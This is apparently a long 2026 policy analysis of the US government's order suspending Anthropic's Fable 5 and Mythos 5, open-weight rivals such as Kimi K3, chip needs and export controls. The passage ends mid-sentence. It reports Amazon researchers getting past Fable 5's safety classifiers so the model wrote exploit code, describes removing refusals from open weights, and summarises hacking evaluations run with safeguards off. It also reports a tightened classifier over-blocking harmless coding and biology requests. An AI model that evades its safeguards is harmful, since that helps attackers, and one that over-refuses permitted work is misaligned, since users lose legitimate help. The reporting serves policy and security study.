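Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

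The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic, demanding a licence for any export or transfer of the models to any "'foreign person' wherever located", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

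The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, Anthropic cut off all of them. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

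Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The approved list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

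In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The exact terms of those promises were still secret in mid-July, according to Spencer Fane.

### From chips to the use of a model

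Earlier controls covered chips and, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced, the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the rule put those weights under a new classification, 4E091, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded models with published weights. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below the threshold in any case, because its final training run, on chips that peak at about 10^15 operations a second, took at most about 10^25 operations.

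Classification 4E091 would have restricted sending model weights abroad. The June order treated answering a foreign customer's question through a hosted model as an export, even though a customer in Paris, for example, receives only the answer and never the weights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never done this before, and officials had told companies in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

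The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Here the government relies on the idea of a "deemed export", under which the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that an answer from a model counts as such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

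The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by distilling its answers. The essay responds that the rules already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from counting as a release, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, an answer should not count as a release just because it can be used for distillation. The analogy is good in law but weaker in practice, because the distillation campaigns that Anthropic later reported ran to more than 180 million messages, and few people reverse-engineer software on that scale.

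The letter's legal basis was also narrower than its reach. Lutnick cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get an item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreign person in the world. In November the department limited remote access to chips more conventionally, by requiring a licence to ship them to the data centre, since such a shipment is plainly an export.

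### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days when Anthropic switched it off. The cloud company Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many different models, reported in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) that Fable 5 had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Adoption was fast, but few companies can have rebuilt their products around the model in that time.

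Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, to American rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or to open-weight models. Opus 4.8 probably cost about half as much as Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, puts the price of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's, and Vercel puts it at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. The main burden of switching was staff time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to find every internal tool that might call the models, reroute it, and check whether contracts or data rules allowed the replacement.

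The clearest account from a customer comes from Legion, a start-up whose software drafts and manages legal cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It sued the government on 23 June, saying that each day without the model "erodes the company's ability to survive" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*). This seems exaggerated, because Legion still had every other model on the market and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Legion would have had a stronger complaint if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, because rivals with all-American staff would have kept the model.

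Users of Mythos 5 lost more. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so security teams had no equivalent to switch to. The approved American organisations could regain access after two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The control therefore lasted longest for friendly foreign security teams, although its stated legal purpose was to keep the model from hostile intelligence services.

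Customers also got back a slightly worse Fable 5. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become more restricted in coding and even in basic biology. These restrictions remained after the order ended and affected both American and foreign users.

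### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

No published figures cover Fable 5's own customers during the 18 days. The nearest evidence is traffic on marketplaces where developers can easily switch between models. *Quantitative Analysis* compiled weekly OpenRouter figures on how much text users sent to each company's models.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
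|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Total traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The figures don't strongly support the blogger's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's lost share. Between the first week and the last, Anthropic lost only 1.5 percentage points, while DeepSeek lost 6.8 and Google lost 3.2, though neither was banned. The 3.1-point loss that the blogger stresses is measured from the week of Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.6 trillion, even with its best model switched off. The blogger also overstates GLM's rise by starting it from zero, since the same post lists about 63 billion tokens a day for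 an older GLM model in early June, or nearly 2% of all traffic.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a strong, cheap new model would have drawn developers anyway. American companies had already been sending Chinese models more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). An OpenRouter analyst attributed this partly to price, saying that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones.

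*Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a Nikkei Asia story published by KrASIA, attributes the rise in Chinese model use more directly to the order. It reports that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June, to 25 trillion tokens. But the story's main example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi because its AI bills were rising sharply.

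In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61%, about where it had been in April, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Any customers who moved expensive work away from Anthropic therefore probably went mostly to another American company. These figures cover the whole month, though, and the model was available for only a few days of it.

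Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could badly damage its reputation. The Reuters report on the prospectus, published in Mint as *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, gives no figure for sales lost in June.

### Security response or ad hoc measure

The government's best argument is that it needed time. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had promoted Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "If you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you. An 18-day refusal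 also harms customers much less than a permanent one.

Anthropic's main reply is that the restricted ability was already available elsewhere. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as those in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models had the same ability. Kimi's weights are open, so a buyer refused Anthropic's models could have downloaded a foreign substitute able to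 identify the flaws in the report.

That doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because officials may have worried less about those few flaws than about what a better technique could unlock. Mythos's abilities lie behind Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that defeats those safeguards broadly. If so, it is puzzling that the government lifted the order after Anthropic had blocked one narrow technique, which does little to rule out a broad one. Perhaps the promises about future releases mattered more to the government than the flaw did.

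Some critics saw the order as political punishment. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, which is evidence against the critics' view, although this was a request rather than an order backed by penalties.

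In a July article that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued that ad hoc controls on models could help China. Neil Shah, a technology analyst, called the ban "a great move for China" in Fortune (2026). On this view, the damage comes from foreign customers losing trust in American suppliers, and it continues after the order ends. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that open-weight models gain from this because no country can suddenly ban their use. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said it was inconsistent for the government to want to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models.

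The traffic figures neither confirm nor refute this argument, because a ministry planning to reduce its dependence on American models would be unlikely to have done so within three weeks. Chinese models also carry a political risk. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models. A government that had downloaded the current ones could keep running them, but they would fall further behind each year.

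### Encryption and Galileo

The history of encryption controls suggests how buyers might respond over a longer period. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software, while American companies lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude, as others have, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost.

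That lesson applies much better to open-weight models than to hosted ones. All Fable 5 customers lost access on the evening of 12 June because they had never held a copy. Encryption was also easier to replace, since a few good programmers could write a strong program from a published method, while training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. A control on a hosted model can therefore work immediately and completely, until someone publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. Moonshot released its much stronger Kimi K3 in July.

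The other case is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its GLONASS network, China created BeiDou and Europe built Galileo, for tens of billions of dollars in total. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance could rule out a shutdown. Lutnick left customers of American models in a similar position when he withdrew the June order but reserved the right to reimpose it.

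Building a national alternative to Claude would be much harder than building Galileo. A navigation satellite works for years, whereas a frontier model soon falls behind. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the annual cost would rise between 32-fold and 525-fold in five years, before a slow public project had finished its first model. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

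They therefore advise smaller countries not to try to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They suggest alternatives such as negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, and keeping open-weight models as a backup. A country that follows this advice would still use American models most of the time, but would keep a weaker model, often Chinese, in case Washington cut off access to the American ones.

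## What a buyer gets from Kimi K3's published weights

Buyers who download an open-weight model have their own copy of it, unlike the customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, and published the model's weights on 27 July for anyone to download.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" for each token, so about 104 billion are active at a time. It accepts text, images and video, up to about a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares it with the best American models of July. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3%, between Fable 5's 88.0% and the 88.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scored 43.5% without tools, well behind Fable 5's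 53.3%.

### Conditions that end with the download

| Condition | Closed model on its provider's servers | K3 on the buyer's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The provider sets them and can ban users | Moonshot's licence, with few limits |
| Monitoring | The provider can check requests for misuse | Nobody outside sees the requests |
| Refusals | The provider can add or tighten filters | The buyer can retrain the model to stop refusing |
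| Price | The provider can raise it | The buyer pays for chips, power and staff |
| Withdrawal | The provider or its government can end access | The copy keeps working |
| Improvements | The provider upgrades the model | The buyer waits for new weights |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses control over how people use the model. Users can remove its safeguards, share copies and run it on private systems. AISI also lists benefits, including having a model that no provider can change or retire.

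Moonshot's in-house coding test, which has 80 tasks, some about cybersecurity, gives a rough idea of how often refusals matter. Fable 5's safeguards sent 13 tasks to a weaker model and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked ten. A security team that has about a sixth or an eighth of its tasks blocked or sent to a weaker model has a reason to prefer K3. Fable 5 still scored higher than K3 overall, 76.9% to 72.9%.

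The licence on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, sets a few conditions. Users must include the copyright notice with copies and obey applicable law. A company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The last two conditions don't apply to internal use, so a bank, ministry or army can run K3 for its own staff without signing an agreement or displaying the name. The licence doesn't forbid any particular purpose, such as weapons work. Moonshot could sue someone who broke the licence but could not disable their copy.

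Buyers who use K3 through a cloud company face more conditions. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot wants Microsoft, Amazon and Google to share up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to Reuters' sources cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*.

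These contracts also make it easier for Washington to intervene. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the courts might treat a free download as a transfer of information that the government can't ban. A contract with a Chinese company is plainly a business transaction, and the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on security grounds. Washington could therefore cut off customers of the big clouds much more easily than companies running their own copies.

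### What K3 can do for a hacker

In a joint assessment dated 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), AISI and its American counterpart CAISI gave K3 two hacking tests. One, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for partial progress, from reproducing a crash, to reading and writing the program's memory at will, to running any code on the target.

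K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 did not reach the final stage, full code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3 could therefore do part of an expert's work on these flaws but could not finish an attack.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

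With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and nobody could ban them for trying. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result suggests that K3 can break into small, weakly protected company networks if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

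AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The gap between 17 steps and 28.5 therefore reflects the models' full ability and overstates how much more help the public gets from the closed ones. Someone with no special access might get further with K3 than with the public version of a better model that keeps refusing.

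### Chips to run K3 and chips to train it

Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights stored in 4-bit numbers, so the minimum memory is easy to calculate:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per H200 ≈ 9.9, or ten H200s

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes, which takes 12 H200s to hold. The chips also need working memory to keep track of users' conversations. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would probably use two servers. Their 16 chips hold 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves about 700 for working memory.

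Sixteen H200s would cost about $430,000 at the $27,000 a chip that Nvidia planned to charge in China. Two eight-chip servers cost about $1.8 million on the mainland's unofficial market in October 2026. Sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, each with 144 gigabytes, would also have enough memory for Kimi K3 and would cost about $590,000.

Training K3 took far more chips. DeepSeek's V3 provides a basis for a rough estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion parameters for each token, according to Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. The arithmetic in a training run grows with the number of tokens and the number of active parameters. If Moonshot also used 22 tokens per parameter, then:

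tokens: 2.8 trillion ÷ 671 billion ≈ 4.2 times as many

active parameters: 104 billion ÷ 37 billion ≈ 2.8 times as many

total work: 4.2 × 2.8 ≈ 12 times as much

Twelve times V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours is about 33 million, or roughly 15,000 H800s for three months. The 16 chips that can run K3 would have needed more than 200 years to train it. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out experiments and the reinforcement learning after basic training. Even if the error is large, training K3 in three months would take several hundred times as many chips as running it.

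Chip controls limit training much more than small-scale use. A buyer can get 16 chips almost as easily as Chinese universities get the few they order at a time. The November 2026 rule would allow unlicensed rentals abroad of up to about 750 chips of this class, enough for more than 40 systems of 16 chips. A training run like K3's would need about 20 times that limit. Because Moonshot published K3's weights, anyone with 16 chips can run a model that took thousands to train.

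Chip controls matter again when a company wants to serve millions of people. A thousand 16-chip systems would take 16,000 chips, as many as the training run. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot also ran one K3 benchmark on weaker H20 chips instead of the usual H100s.

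Most users have little reason to run K3 themselves. Willison found that seven providers offered it on OpenRouter the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens. Sixteen H200s cost $430,000, which would buy about 29 billion output tokens at that price, and a private system also needs electricity and staff. Analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own hardware, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. Anyone may download the weights, but the users who escape every condition are mostly large organisations and those with a strong reason to avoid a provider.

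### Who uses open-weight models

American companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly because the models are cheap, but also for the control they offer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test that went wrong, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company under attack can't easily wait for its legitimate requests to get through a provider's filters.

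American companies may use Chinese open models more than they disclose. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese and American researchers engage with these models at similar rates, and that authors at American companies mention them in papers. But American patents almost never mention them, though they often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama. Jin and colleagues think patents understate the commercial use of Chinese models because legal review and fear of political attention keep companies from naming them.

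Much of this use happens on American chips in American-owned data centres. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Bresnick thinks this undermines Washington's aim of leading in both chips and models, because American infrastructure helps Chinese models win users worldwide and earns money for the labs that made them. The November rule on rentals does not stop an American company from running a Chinese model on as many chips as it likes.

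Governments want open weights as insurance against losing access to a vendor's model. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights has more control than one relying on a vendor, because no vendor can take the capability away. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build its own system for running models in sensitive government work for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt an open-weight model to its national language for a few million more. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 chips for training frontier models costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cheaper system would not match frontier models, but it would have let a ministry keep working during the 18 days in June when Fable 5 was unavailable.

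The Chinese military also uses open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. K3 would suit such buyers well, since they could run it on a network with no outside connection and its licence does not prohibit military use. But the Chinese army probably depends on publication less than other users do, because it could ask Moonshot for the weights directly. Publication matters more to armies and armed groups without such ties to a leading lab.

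### How far open models trail closed ones

A downloaded model does not improve, so the lag matters more the longer a buyer plans to keep it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI's mid-2026 estimates ranged from four months, based on 70 tasks that each tested a particular skill, to seven months, based on simulated networks that require long chains of steps. AISI trusts the task-based estimate more because it has more tasks than networks. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was six to seven months behind.

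| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Ahmed's late-November estimate of up to nine months is still the latest. About half a year is a reasonable working figure for the gap, and there is a good chance it is widening.

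Developers report better results from their own tests. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. In Moonshot's tests, the new model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It did much worse on the broader Artificial Analysis index.

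Buyers may accept models that are several months behind because they cost much less. AISI calculated that one 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse. Dangerous abilities can also spread within six months. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

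### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company opened the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. This introduced the young company to American developers, let cloud companies serve users Moonshot lacked the chips to serve, and reassured customers who did not want to send sensitive data to a Chinese firm. Moonshot has grown quickly despite giving the weights away. In October it was aiming for annualised revenue of $2 billion by the end of 2026, up from $1 billion in August, and planning to list in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

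The need for other companies' chips links publication to export controls. Jin and colleagues looked for a broader effect by measuring how often developers "forked" (made their own working copies of) code repositories related to language models around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked repository and 0.012 per American-linked one, a difference of about 13 forks a week for every 100 repositories. The difference was largest around the controls on advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

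This evidence is consistent with the controls having encouraged openness, but it doesn't prove that they did. Forks show that developers use open software, but companies decide whether to publish their models, and they have their own commercial reasons. Jin and colleagues also trace China's official support for open development to 2015, well before the chip controls, and say that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened. The controls probably strengthened a strategy that already made sense for companies with little money, few chips and no reputation abroad.

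Alibaba's behaviour fits that explanation. It owns China's largest cloud business and can sell its own computing power, so it has less to gain from letting others host its best model. It has kept its most advanced Qwen models for its own customers, and Ahmed notes that its new Qwen 4 is closed.

### Signs that publication could become rarer

Labs are already attaching more conditions to their releases. Moonshot added the payment clause with Kimi K3; the licence for its predecessor, K2, only required very large businesses to display the model's name. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training. The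 published version solved 81% of the problems on a test of writing exploits, while a version trained without that restriction solved 90.5%. Users can't undo this restriction as easily as they can remove a refusal, because it limits what the model learns, but its effect in Moonshot's test was modest.

The United States could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July, after reports that Washington was considering such limits, the Little Tech Association wrote to the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking the government to let Americans keep using models already available worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the letter distinguishes between using a service that a Chinese company operates and running published weights on American computers. The association accepted tougher rules for such services in government and critical infrastructure, but accepted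 them for the weights only if a foreign company kept some control or access.

China may also limit what its labs release. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. Mint reports that the proposals cover technologies associated with malware and AI tools for finding software flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order in June, by contrast, treated the use of a hosted model as an export.

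The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. That seems to protect K3 better than its successors. Beijing could not recall K3's weights in any case, but officials might still refuse a simplified licence for a later model, perhaps because they considered it too good at hacking. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry issues a final list.

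Woodward and Rogoyski advise that governments relying on open models as insurance should keep lawfully obtained weights and the computers to run them, instead of counting on downloading the weights later.

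## Whether published weights undo another developer's restraint

A developer sometimes limits who can buy a model because it thinks the model is too dangerous to sell to everyone. If a rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the people the first developer refused can download that one.

Developers have used delay as a safety measure since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and published it in stages because it feared misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 tests whether delay still works when other companies publish strong models every few months.

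### What Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The UK's AISI also tested the model and called it a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

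Anthropic limited access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to find and fix flaws. The limit excluded ordinary security firms as well as criminals. Anthropic said that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". It therefore expected substitutes from the start and was trying to give defenders time.

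A public release also needed safeguards that could block attacks without blocking defensive work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built these and knew of no other developer that had. In June it released a newer model as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners, and it did the same with version 5.1. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. Anthropic now sells the model to anyone and restricts only its riskiest abilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to these abilities.

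OpenAI also limits who can use its hacking models, through a programme called Daybreak. It added new access tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

### Whether an open-weight model had matched it by December

By December 2026 an open-weight model had probably matched April's Mythos Preview on some hacking tasks, but none had matched the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to by then.

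As early as 1 July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The evidence came from narrow tests of finding flaws, but a hacker also has to exploit them. On AISI's wider tests, GLM-5.2 matched only closed models older than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did better in July but could not finish an attack on Chrome.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, is a better candidate. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that it crossed the threshold that had made Mythos seem so dangerous. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at hacking. This fits Lambert's claim only if we count back from October, when Epoch published the estimate, which gives March or April. Counting back from the model's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two models have also done similar work on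 the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent security patches, according to Anthropic, while GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases. Anthropic counted patches and Epoch counted releases, so we can't use these figures to rank the models.

Two other tests late in the year compared open-weight models with closed ones. In one, A Security, an Israeli company, planted 14 flaws in each of several invented web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But Mythos was not among the five, and planted flaws are probably easier to find than unknown ones in a browser.

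Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models break into simulated company networks. The Romanian news agency Mediafax summarised the results in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

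The best closed models had also improved. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every run they completed, devising new techniques along the way, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that K3 had nearly equalled on command-line work in July, failed in every run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, an attacker limited to open-weight models in December 2026 had at best roughly the capability that Anthropic's partners had in April.

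### If an equal model is one download away

The argument that one developer's openness defeats another's restraint goes like this:

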